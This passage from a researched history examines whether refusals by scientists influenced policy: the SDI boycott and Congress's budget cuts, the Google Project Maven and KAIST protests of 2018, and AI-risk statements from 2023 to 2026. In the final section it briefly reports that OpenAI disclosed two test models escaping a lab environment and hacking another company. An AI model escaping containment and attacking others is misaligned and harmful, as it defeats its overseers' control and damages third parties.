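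Peer pressure could also have increased the number of signers. The Hart poll is a useful check because physicists answered it by telephone, away from their departments. In the poll, 54% called SDI a step in the wrong direction, close to the 57% of faculty at the 20 top-rated departments who signed the pledge. The two groups differ, so the similarity proves little by itself, but it gives no sign that pressure created the opposition.

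### Whether the SDI office needed them

Ionson had once said his orders were to get the country's most brilliant minds involved. After many of them refused, he said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". In October 1987 a spokesman for the SDI office said the boycott had had "absolutely no impact", because a large and capable group was already working on the programme. Asked whether that group was less capable than those who had refused, the spokesman called the question hypothetical.

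SDI funding to academic institutions rose despite the boycott, from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, in constant dollars, and was still $101 million in 1987. At Cornell, where Gronlund and Wright had written their pledge, the electrical engineer J. R. Shealy used SDI money to grow semiconductor crystals. Parnas had never expected his own departure to stop the programme, but he argued that there would be no programme if everyone who shared his conclusion refused to work on it.

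Abrahamson gave a different answer from his office's spokesman. A year after dismissing the opponents as a few diehards, he admitted he was disappointed and that the campaign to sign people up was "having a lot of impact". He was concerned about the signers' opposition rather than unfilled jobs, saying that many of them were people he would very much have liked "to have in favor of what we're doing".

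## Whether the Star Wars boycott moved Congress and the public

Abrahamson needed scientists on his side partly because Congress set his budget. Every year, Congress voted less money for SDI than the Reagan administration requested. The size of the cut is a rough measure of how much legislators doubted the programme. If the pledge added to their doubts, they should have cut deeper after they heard of it.

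### How much Congress cut

The Defense Department got most of the SDI money, and the Energy Department got the rest for its weapons laboratories, whose work included the X-ray laser. The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* gives the Defense figures for every year. For the two departments together, Physics Today's *SDI* (January 1987) covers 1985 to 1987, and its *Physicists Dismayed by NSF's Many Cuts in Congress's Hard-Times 1988 Budget* covers 1988. Amounts are in billions of dollars. Fiscal years begin the previous October, so fiscal 1987 started in October 1986.

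| Fiscal year | Defense request | Defense appropriation | Cut | Request with Energy | Appropriation with Energy | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 22% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 19% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 24% | 4.0 | 3.1 | 22% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 33% | 5.4 | 3.5 | 35% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 31% | 5.7 | 3.9 | 32% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 18% | – | – | – |

The agency rounds its figures to the nearest $100 million, so percentages for the small early budgets are imprecise. By Physics Today's exact figures, the Defense cut was 21% for 1985 and 26% for 1986.

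Accounts from the time disagree about how much Congress cut from the 1987 SDI request. Scribner's *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast* reports a cut from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, or 27%, while Physics Today reports a cut from $5.35 billion to $3.5 billion, or 35%. Scribner's figures are both correct, but they cover different budgets. The $4.8 billion is what the defence secretary requested for his own department, as he confirmed in a covering letter to the Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on SDI 1986* (1986), whereas the $3.5 billion also includes more than $300 million for the Energy Department. The cut was 33% for Defense alone and 35% for the two departments together.

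A similar mistake probably explains why Physics Today reported that SDI research money fell by 3.7% in 1988, from $3.7 billion. The $3.7 billion matches the 1987 total for both departments in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Hildreth, 1987), a Congressional Research Service brief, plus a late supplement of $75 million. The 1988 figure covers only the Defense Department. When both years are counted the same way, SDI's budget rose in 1988.

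The small cut for 1989 is also misleading because the administration had lowered its request. In early 1987 it was planning to ask for $6.3 billion for 1989, according to the Congressional Budget Office testimony of Hale (1987), but it eventually asked for $4.5 billion. The $3.7 billion Congress provided was 41% below the earlier plan.

### Before and after the pledge

Congress approved SDI's 1985 funding in 1984, before the pledge existed. It is less clear whether the pledge affected the 1986 budget, because Gronlund and Wright started collecting signatures in May 1985 and Congress finished the budget that winter. But opponents were already seeking cuts in April because SDI was spending its money slowly. Five months into the fiscal year, it had spent only $34.5 million of the nearly $1.4 billion it had received, or 2.5%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Program's Foes Seek to Cut 1986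 Appropriation*. Pentagon research programmes had historically spent about 48% in their first year.

By October, when the pledge had reached just over 40 campuses, the bill authorising the 1986 programme already limited SDI to $2.75 billion. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Votes $2.5 Billion for ‘Star Wars’ Research* that a House panel voted that month for $2.5 billion, against the $3.7 billion Reagan wanted. The pledge can have had little to do with the final figure, which was also $2.75 billion.

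That leaves 1985 and 1986 as the "before" years. Congress cut 24% of the Defense request across those two years and 32% across 1987 and 1988. The extra eight points would have been about $400 million in 1987. If 1989 also counts as an "after" year, the later average falls to 28% and about half of the difference disappears.

The break is sharper in the growth rate. By Hale's figures, Defense Department spending on SDI grew 85% after inflation in 1986 and 17% in 1987. But spending on a new programme often doubles once and then grows more slowly, so some of that slowdown would have happened without critics.

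Congress votes on a defence programme twice, first in an authorisation bill that approves it and then in an appropriation bill that supplies the money. The House and Senate each take a position on both, which gives four more series to check. These are the percentages by which each position fell short of the Defense request:

| Fiscal year | House authorisation | House appropriation | Senate authorisation | Senate appropriation |
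|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 22% | 39% | 11% | 11% |
| 1986 | 32% | 32% | 19% | 19% |
| 1987 | 40% | 35% | 19% | 29% |
| 1988 | 40% | 40% | 13% | 31% |
| 1989 | 22% | 29% | 0% | 31% |

Cuts deepened after the pledge in the first and last columns but hardly changed in the other two. The House's appropriation was already 39% below the request in 1984, before anyone had signed the pledge. A single column could make the pledge look either decisive or useless, depending on which one was chosen. The most interesting change is in the last column, where the Senate's cut grew from 11% to 29% while Republicans still controlled the chamber.

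For fiscal 1991, Congress cut the Defense Department's Star Wars request from $4.5 billion to $2.9 billion, or 36%. This cut was deeper than any in the 1980s, even though nearly all the American signers had joined the pledge by 1986. The Cold War was ending, and Congress evidently did not need a boycott to make a cut that large.

The boycott did not create Congress's doubts about SDI, because Congress was already cutting the program by more than a fifth before it could have heard of the pledge. The boycott may have contributed to the deeper cuts of 1987 and 1988, but so may anything else that changed after the winter of 1985–86.

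### What people in Washington said

Most of the testimony about the boycott's influence comes from an article by Steve Nadis in the antiwar magazine Science for the People, on how scientists were stopping SDI. Nadis wrongly credited the Göttingen physicists with stopping a German bomb programme, but the testimony he quotes is still worth considering because several of the people who gave it were in a position to know.

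Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana said he knew of no recent programme that had provoked so much concern among scientists and engineers, and that they "tore the veil of hype" from SDI. Representative George Brown of California called their opposition the "third major uprising of the nation's scientists" over weapons policy. The first, against atmospheric nuclear tests in the late 1950s, preceded the test-ban treaty of 1963, and the second, against antiballistic missiles about ten years later, preceded the 1972 treaty that limited them. Brown's comparison is generous to the scientists, since both treaties also required Soviet agreement.

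Johnston was himself a critic of SDI and gained from having scientists behind him. His praise shows that the protest helped legislators who wanted cuts, but not that it changed anyone's mind. Robert Herman, a lobbyist for the Union of Concerned Scientists, made a similarly modest claim when he said the boycott gave opponents more ammunition.

Congressional aides were more cautious than the senators. One who worked on SDI said support for it in Congress was now "very thin", but he could not say how much of the change was due to the boycott alone, only that "it all adds up". A Senate aide said that some scientists had said they would not work on SDI, others had said they did work on it and were worried, and Congress came away with a sense that the programme had been "oversold, overhyped". Other aides told the magazine that the boycott was the biggest thing so far in the case against Star Wars.

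The Senate aide's remark bears on refusal because outsiders who refuse to work on a programme and insiders who complain about it are open to different objections. Outsiders may not know enough, and insiders may be nursing grievances. Hearing the same worry from both groups makes each explanation less likely. But the aide was describing an accumulation, and the refusals were only one part of it.

Abrahamson's admission in the autumn of 1986 that "we're losing a little bit" carries more weight than Johnston's praise because it was against his interest. But he was also complaining that his opponents went out and signed people up while the government did not, and an official in that position has some reason to exaggerate the opposition. His office later denied any impact, but the spokesman was talking about staffing, so the denial does not contradict him.

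Other witnesses attributed SDI's troubles to causes other than the pledge. Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, said SDI was "in real trouble", citing the cuts and congressional limits on testing. Physics Today, which had followed the pledge closely, published a long article in January 1987 on why SDI was losing momentum. The article covered cost, technology, arms control and the election but did not mention the boycott.

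### Other reasons to cut

The federal deficit is the most obvious rival explanation. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act required automatic spending cuts to reduce it. Reagan could shield SDI's Defense Department money from those cuts for fiscal 1986, as Hildreth explains, but he no longer had that power for fiscal 1987. The first budget after the pledge became widely known was therefore also the first in which SDI had no special protection, which makes the timing test harder to interpret.

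The deficit alone does not explain why SDI lost more than other programmes. In March 1986 the Senate Budget Committee voted to cut $25 billion, or 8%, from a Defense request of $311.6 billion, according to Physics Today. Congress cut SDI by 33% that year. The stock market crash of October 1987 then forced a budget summit between Reagan and congressional leaders, and the 1988 budget cut about 16% from the Pentagon's whole research request and 31% from SDI's.

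Part of this difference arose because the administration requested far more growth for SDI than for other programmes. For 1988 it wanted a real increase of 56% in the Defense Department's SDI funding, which Hale thought was presumably meant to make up for the previous year's cut. Legislators find it easier to refuse an increase than to take away money that a laboratory is already spending. Despite the cuts, SDI's share of Pentagon research funds rose from under 4% in 1984 to almost 9% in 1987.

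Arms control gave Congress another reason to restrict SDI. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the Reagan administration adopted a looser reading of it that left more room for SDI. Scribner reports that this upset many members of Congress. Congress first stated in law that SDI research should comply with existing treaties, then required a report on what the looser reading would mean. In 1987 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to bar spending on testing or developing mobile space-based missile-defence weapons without Congress's consent. Reagan threatened a veto, and the defence bill ran into a filibuster. The pledge's signers also worried about the treaty, but legislators had little need for physicists to point out the reinterpretation.

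Congress also had its own sources of information on the technology. In September 1985 its Office of Technology Assessment concluded that funding SDI at the planned rate would mean settling for immature technologies in the early 1990s. In May 1986 a staff report for three Democratic senators counted almost half of SDI's projects as restructured or reduced. That month 49 senators, nine of them Republicans, signed a letter objecting that "budget growth in SDI has outpaced the progress in technology". On 12 August 1986 the House voted to cut SDI's Defense Department authorisation from $3.4 billion to $2.85 billion and its Energy Department funding from $371 million to $279 million. Voteview's *Key Vote 99th Congress > House > Vote 739* gives the count as 239 to 176.

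Johnston and Senator William Proxmire went further in March 1987 with a report based on interviews with more than 60 scientists doing SDI research. It found that a defence built in the near term would destroy at most 16% of incoming Soviet warheads. Senators who can send staff to question a project's scientists learn more from those interviews than from a professor elsewhere declining a grant. The pledge would have meant most to voters and to members of Congress without such access.

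The American Physical Society's study came out a month later. Its panel examined directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams) and found that it would take at least a decade of intensive research to learn whether they could provide an effective defence. Gwynne reports in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that this cast doubt on recent decisions to deploy a simple version of SDI quickly. SDI's supporters questioned whether the panel should have interpreted its subject so broadly. The study was probably harder to dismiss than the pledge, since it answered a technical question and did not call for a refusal. But SDI's managers had already been moving money towards simpler weapons that destroy missiles by hitting them, and those weapons' share of SDI's weapons budget rose from 38% in 1984 to 46% in 1987.

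Congress made the largest of the cuts in the 1987 budget, which it passed in October 1986. That study, the 1987 Johnston–Proxmire report and the election of November 1986, in which Democrats took control of the Senate and some of SDI's supporters lost to avowed opponents, all came too late to explain it. All three came before the 1988 budget, as did the crash, yet the cut for 1988 was slightly smaller. Perhaps Congress had already settled on roughly how much it would spend, and new arguments no longer changed that amount much.

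The pledge, the May 1986 letter from the senators, and the open letter that laboratory scientists were circulating that spring all came in time to influence the 1987 budget. That was also the first budget in which the program was not protected from deficit cuts, and the budget figures cannot be used to separate the effects of these factors.

### What Congress took from the scientists

Congress's decisions about SDI, apart from how much to spend, are another clue to the boycott's influence. The pledge's organisers wanted to help halt the programme. The laboratory scientists asked Congress to limit it to exploratory research, and most physicists in the Hart poll would have agreed.

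Congress ended up closer to the laboratory scientists. Its 1988 spending law described SDI as a long-term research programme and a hedge against Soviet efforts, and warned that SDI should not become so ambitious that it undercut other military programmes. The law also barred money for engineering development or deployment of space-based interceptors. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)* (1988) reports that Congress still had serious questions about strategic defence in general, deployment in phases, the military requirements for the first phase and the particular system proposed. But Congress never went back to the budgets the Pentagon had planned before Reagan's 1983 speech. For 1987 it provided about $1 billion more than that plan, roughly a third of the increase Reagan wanted.

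One act of Congress also matched a refuser's specific argument. Parnas resigned over the software in June 1985, and the defence appropriation for fiscal 1986 set aside $700,000 for the Office of Technology Assessment to study SDI's software requirements and its ability to survive attack. His resignation may not have prompted the study, since the problem was already known. The SDI office had set up its own panel on battle-management computing before he resigned.

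The boycott did not stop SDI, but there is fairly good evidence that scientists' criticism contributed to the deeper cuts. The timing fits, the senators' letter made a technical complaint, and aides and Abrahamson, who were on opposite sides, both acknowledged an effect. The evidence that refusing the money added much to the criticism is weak. Nobody in Congress is on record as changing a vote because of the pledge, and similar warnings came from people who had refused nothing. In October 1986, for instance, a poll found that 98% of National Academy of Sciences members in the most relevant fields thought SDI could not effectively defend the civilian population.

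Even a small contribution by the boycott to Congress's budget cuts would have mattered. The cuts forced SDI's managers to shelve space-based lasers and drop some competing approaches. In March 1988 Reagan said that congressional cuts had set the programme back by one to two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Demands That Congress Keep ‘Star Wars’ Alive*. If the pledge caused even a small part of that delay, it slowed SDI more by influencing Congress than by depriving the programme of physicists.

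### What the public made of it

The best evidence about the public comes from two polls in which CBS News and The New York Times asked whether a Star Wars system could work. In January 1985, before the pledge, 62% said yes and 23% said no, and in November, while the pledge was spreading through physics departments, 58% said yes and 27% said no. Physics Today took the figures from a roundup of surveys in *Public Opinion*, a magazine of the American Enterprise Institute.

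A four-point shift between two polls may be only sampling error, since each poll questions a random sample and comparing them combines the errors of both. If each had reached 1,000 people, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 4.3 points in one comparison out of twenty, even if nobody had changed their mind. With 1,500 people in each, that threshold falls to about 3.5 points. Four points lies between the two, so the shift is suggestive at best.

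Even if the shift was real, the pledge is only one possible cause. Parnas had been in the newspapers since July, and Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva that November, where SDI was a main point of dispute. The November poll also came six months before the organisers announced their 6,500 signatures in Washington, so it could not have measured the effect of the campaign at its height.

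The wording of a poll matters as much as its sample size. The editors of the magazine *Public Opinion* noted that on a complicated subject "responses bounce all over, depending on which nerve the pollsters touch". Even physicists' answers in the Hart poll depended on whether it asked about deployment or research. Support is likely to be higher when a question offers protection from nuclear missiles than when it mentions the price or the arms race. The CBS question was valuable because it was the only one the magazine found that asked, without a complicated explanation first, whether the system could work. It did not ask whether people wanted the system, but the magazine concluded that a slight majority of Americans thought Star Wars was a good idea.

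The gap between physicists and the public is more informative than the change between January and November. Two-thirds of the physicists in the Hart poll thought it unlikely that SDI could protect the whole population, while 58% of the public thought such a system could work. The questions differed, but the signers' main technical point had clearly not reached most people by the end of 1985.

The organisers' experience in 1987 suggests why. Gronlund spoke to almost 300 peace activists at a conference in Austin, Texas, and found that fewer than half had heard of the boycott. The proportion among ordinary voters was presumably much smaller. She concluded that public opinion had not played a big role so far. Kogut complained that the administration's claimed successes made the front page, while the physicists who debunked them got "page 270". Newspapers had covered Parnas, one man with a story,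 but a list of several thousand professors who would not apply for grants was harder to turn into news.

People who did hear the physicists may have found them persuasive. After Weissman spoke at Eureka College, which Reagan had attended, a poll found two-thirds of the senior class opposed to Star Wars. However, nobody seems to have polled them beforehand, and it is unclear whether any effect came from his refusal or his arguments.

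The evidence that the boycott changed public opinion is very weak, and there is somewhat better evidence that many people never noticed it. The clearest case of the refusal itself persuading someone is a man who told Wright after his talk in Philadelphia that hearing about scientists who refused the money had "really convinced" him. Wright said he did not know how many other people felt that way.

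## Refusals over military AI at Google and KAIST, 2018

The physicists who boycotted SDI wanted to influence Congress, and many of the people they hoped to reach never heard of them. In the spring of 2018, engineers and computer scientists pressured two institutions that cared much more about their opinion. Google was selling AI to the Pentagon, and KAIST, a leading South Korean university, had opened a laboratory with an arms maker. Google made concessions within three months and KAIST within days.

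### The Google staff who objected to Project Maven

Project Maven began in April 2017, when the Pentagon approved a plan by Marine colonel Drew Cukor to have AI search drone footage for people and vehicles. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project, Kraus (2026) writes that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after they found some uses for it, more than half of its detections were wrong.

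Google won its part of the work in September 2017. According to The Intercept (2018), it tried to conceal the contract by working through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. Executives played down the deal as worth $9 million, though the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

Word of the Maven contract spread among Google's staff in late February 2018, and Gizmodo and The Intercept made it public in March. Employees then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures on 4 April (Washington Times, 2018) and nearly 4,000 by May. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter.

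About a dozen employees resigned, and Gizmodo (2018) spoke to several of them. Some thought humans should do such potentially lethal work, or that Google should stay out of military work altogether. Others complained that executives had stopped listening, and some also mentioned Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its problems with diversity. One called leaving "the strongest possible statement". Resigning was probably easier for them than it would have been in most industries. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) cites pay of $300,000 to $500,000 a year for AI specialists with little experience, and notes that many tech workers could move to similarly well-paid jobs.

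Google replied that it was only providing open-source software, which the military could have used without Google's help, and that the system flagged images for humans to review. In May Gizmodo thought the protest had done little to sway the company. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would work on Maven until March 2019 and then not renew the contract. Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven* quotes Gizmodo's report that Greene said the backlash had been terrible for the company. The Intercept had published the $250 million figure only the day before, so nobody can say how much the dozen resignations, the thousands of signatures or the leaks contributed to the decision.

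Later that month Google published AI principles in which it promised not to develop weapons, other technology mainly meant to injure people, or surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. It said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. The employees had asked for a broader ban. It is unclear whether the pledge would have ruled out Maven, since Google had always maintained that the system only picked out images for people to check. But in October the company withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

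### What became of Maven and the pledge

The Pentagon kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended in 2019, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020. Microsoft took on $30 million of Maven-related work in 2019 and Amazon took on $20 million in 2020, according to DatacenterDynamics. Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019) reported that Anduril, a defence start-up, had also joined the project.

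Palantir, a data-analysis company whose Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down, gained the most. It had started working with Cukor's team in 2018 on a platform for displaying Maven's detections, which became the Maven Smart System. Poulson, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, questions the common claim that Palantir took over from Google, because public records do not show what Amazon and Microsoft continued to do. Google later won a small contract to sell the Pentagon AI for processing aerial images.

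After an American drone strike killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul, a member of the Maven team wrote that they would still be alive if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. The claim is hard to test. Better detection might have saved them, but Kraus also points out that faster targeting can lead commanders to order more strikes, and considers the overall effect on civilian deaths unclear.

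By 2026 Maven was central to how the United States fought. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible without it. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a formal, budgeted programme.

Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came just weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. Google explained in *Responsible AI* that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it.

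In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the number later reached about 1,000. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that management told staff Google "proudly" worked with the military.

The article gives several reasons for the smaller number of signatures. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, said that the company responded to that protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened employees' position. A researcher at Google DeepMind said many colleagues did not know about the deal because management had never clearly announced it. A thousand signatures gathered under those conditions may represent as much opposition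 as four thousand did in 2018, though an outsider might conclude from the drop that Google's staff had stopped minding.

### The boycott of KAIST

KAIST opened its Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence on 20 February 2018, in partnership with Hanwha Systems. *The Korea Times* reported that the joint project might produce an AI-based missile, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters, and said such weapons could find and destroy targets without human control.

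Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban on autonomous weapons, each wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin. Neither received an answer, as far as Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, knew. Russell, quoted in Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, said Walsh waited two weeks and then asked colleagues to join a boycott.

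In their *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018) said they would not visit KAIST, host visitors from it or contribute to any research project involving it. The boycott would last until Shin assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The published letter lists 57 signatories, though press reports gave the number as 56. They came from 30 countries, not including South Korea, and included the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

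The organisers planned to release the letter on 4 April. Walsh had been asking KAIST about the centre since early March, but the university responded only after a newspaper asked it about the boycott. It promised not to conduct research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Walsh at first said this left "some questions unanswered", according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) reported that by 9 April the signers had accepted Shin's assurances and called off the boycott.

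KAIST kept the centre open and its contract with Hanwha in place. Russell called the outcome the best the signers could have hoped for short of KAIST repudiating the contract, and said that many of them planned to monitor the university's work. But they had no right to inspect that work, and a broken promise would have been hard to prove because governments had not agreed on what counted as an autonomous weapon. KAIST may have changed its plans, or it may never have intended to build what the newspaper described.

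### How reputation gave the refusers influence

Google could have replaced a dozen engineers, and KAIST could have run its centre without foreign visitors. Both gave way because a refusal can damage an employer's reputation as well as deprive it of labour. The damage may be greatest among customers, potential recruits, or peers.

The refusal at Google put the company at risk of losing customers and recruits. Belfield argues that a company selling to the public is more exposed to public opinion than one like Palantir, which relies on a few large clients. One employee who resigned told Gizmodo they had realised they could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join Google. If many employees felt that way, the company stood to lose far more than a dozen engineers, at a time when skilled AI workers were scarce.

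A research university's standing depends partly on whether leading scientists abroad will visit it, invite its staff and publish with them. KAIST could not get this from anyone else, so the signers were hard to replace even though none of them worked there. They also risked very little, since most probably had no project at KAIST to give up. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of conviction, like a pledge from physicists who would never have sought SDI money. This mattered less here because the signers were mainly trying to put pressure on KAIST, and the boycott they threatened would have hurt the university far more than it hurt them.

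The Pentagon wanted software that other companies were willing to sell, so the protest at Google changed which company did the work. It may also have moved the work to people less likely to object, since staff who join a defence contractor know what it does, whereas Laura Nolan said that Google's employees had not expected to work for one. Hanwha could presumably have found another partner too if KAIST had ended the contract.

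Employees also have less influence through their employer's reputation when its rivals all do the same thing. By May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms like Google's, and Google could point to them. Only Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged this in court.

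Public anger still had some effect on OpenAI, which had signed after saying it supported Anthropic's limits. Customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a guarantee against some kinds of mass domestic surveillance that Google's lacked, though other parts might undermine it. Google had faced less scrutiny, including from its own staff.

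### What the public learned

The public learned more from the leaks than from the resignations. Before March 2018 outsiders did not know that Google was working on Maven, and without The Intercept's reporting they would not have known how much money the company expected from it. Employees also told Gizmodo something only insiders could report, that management had promised an update on its ethics policy within a few weeks but the policy had still not appeared. The resignations showed that some staff had heard the company's explanation in several internal debates and found it too weak to justify staying.

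The KAIST boycotters had no inside information. Their concern came from a newspaper article, and Russell wrote to a former KAIST president, Steve Kang, who apparently had not known about the contract. But the boycott made KAIST state publicly what its centre would not do, which polite letters had failed to achieve, and it brought the story to readers outside South Korea.

### Whether any rule followed

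It is hard to trace any law or government rule to the KAIST boycott. Walsh hoped it would "add urgency" to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that began the following Monday (Future of Life Institute, 2018). Twenty-two countries already supported a ban on such weapons. In a 2026 book, Manson finds that more than a decade of such efforts had achieved little, and the diplomats still had not agreed on a definition of autonomy.

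The Google protest led to a government rule, though a weak one. In *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, Klare (2019) writes that after the revolt at Google, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group, for ethical principles on AI. The Pentagon knew that it would need Silicon Valley's experts and feared more resistance. The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons added pressure. Eric Schmidt, former executive chairman of Google's parent company, chaired the board. After 15 months it recommended that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Klare connects "equitable" to the Google protesters' worry that target-identification systems might be biased.

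The Pentagon adopted the principles in February 2020. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran its AI centre, said that if they had existed when Maven began, "maybe we would have had a different outcome" with Google, according to a news report in the CIMPLE (2020) database. Shanahan also said they were helping to win back the technology industry, PBS reported. This is unusually direct evidence that a refusal changed government policy, because the official responsible linked the two himself. But he was worried about losing the industry's help. The department was trying to reassure engineers whose work it wanted, and the protest may not have changed its own view of the risks.

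The principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and Shanahan said they were deliberately broad to avoid tying soldiers to rules that might become outdated. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who had signed the KAIST letter, worried that they were "a bit of an ethics-washing project". The principles did not settle what the military could do with a company's models. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over this in contracts, with the Pentagon insisting on "any lawful use" and Anthropic wanting explicit limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

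The government also became more secretive about Maven. Not long after the Google controversy, the project became exempt from requests for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Its budget is classified. Kraus does not say the protest caused the exemption, though the timing suggests it may have. Manson needed hundreds of interviews to piece together what the project had done.

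## Signed statements on AI risk, 2023–2026

The protests at Google and KAIST carried a threat that staff might leave or foreign scientists might stay away. Since 2023, people worried about AI have mostly signed statements that carry no such threat, and most of the signers who built AI for a living kept doing so. Five of the statements drew wide attention.

| Date | What the signers asked for | Number of signers | Who they mostly were |
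|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A six-month pause in training the most powerful models | Over 30,000 | Researchers and members of the public |
| May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | Several hundred | AI researchers and company heads |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold | Over 50,000 | Scientists, public figures and members of the public |
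| July 2026 | US support for tools to pace automated AI development | 1,171, later 1,324 | Employees of frontier AI companies |
| November 2026 | Rejection of Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" | Over 1,000 | Academics, campaigners and technology founders |

### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed it. Signing took a minute on a website, and the organisers at first accepted names without checking them. Most signers were asking other people's companies to stop. Musk, who could have set an example, launched a rival AI company, xAI, within four months.

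Researchers who study AI's existing harms objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks. No company paused, and *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that research continued and that later systems are substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, and called for the world to make reducing it "a global priority". Signers gave up nothing by signing, because the statement called for no specific action from anyone. They included Hinton, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, uses it as an example of a statement so agreeable that it is meaningless.

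In May 2023, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, the technology their own companies were building. Most businesses would avoid publicizing such a danger in their products. Critics replied that the warning also advertised how powerful the products were. Still, politicians who raised the subject could now cite the people building the technology. That November, 28 countries met in Britain and acknowledged that AI could do "catastrophic" harm. The statement may have helped bring this about, though ChatGPT had already made governments pay attention.

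### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), the Future of Life Institute published a second demand, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and until there was "strong public buy-in".

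The organisers wanted a broad range of signers. Those Hardin names in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* include Bengio, Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. None of the signers he names worked at a frontier AI company. They had little to lose by signing and no inside knowledge to reveal, but a legislator could see that people across parties and professions shared the concern.

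In a poll the institute published at the same time, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, turned the second figure into a claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support that claim, since people can dislike unregulated development without opposing the race, and some respondents were presumably undecided.

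No government adopted the prohibition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the policy writer Dean Ball and others criticised the statement for giving no detail on how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus gives people a reason to work out the details. Nine months later Ball, by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI, signed another statement, which called for those details.

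### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a lab environment and hacked another company. All the signers worked at frontier AI companies. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They argued that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and forms of governance that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

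The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

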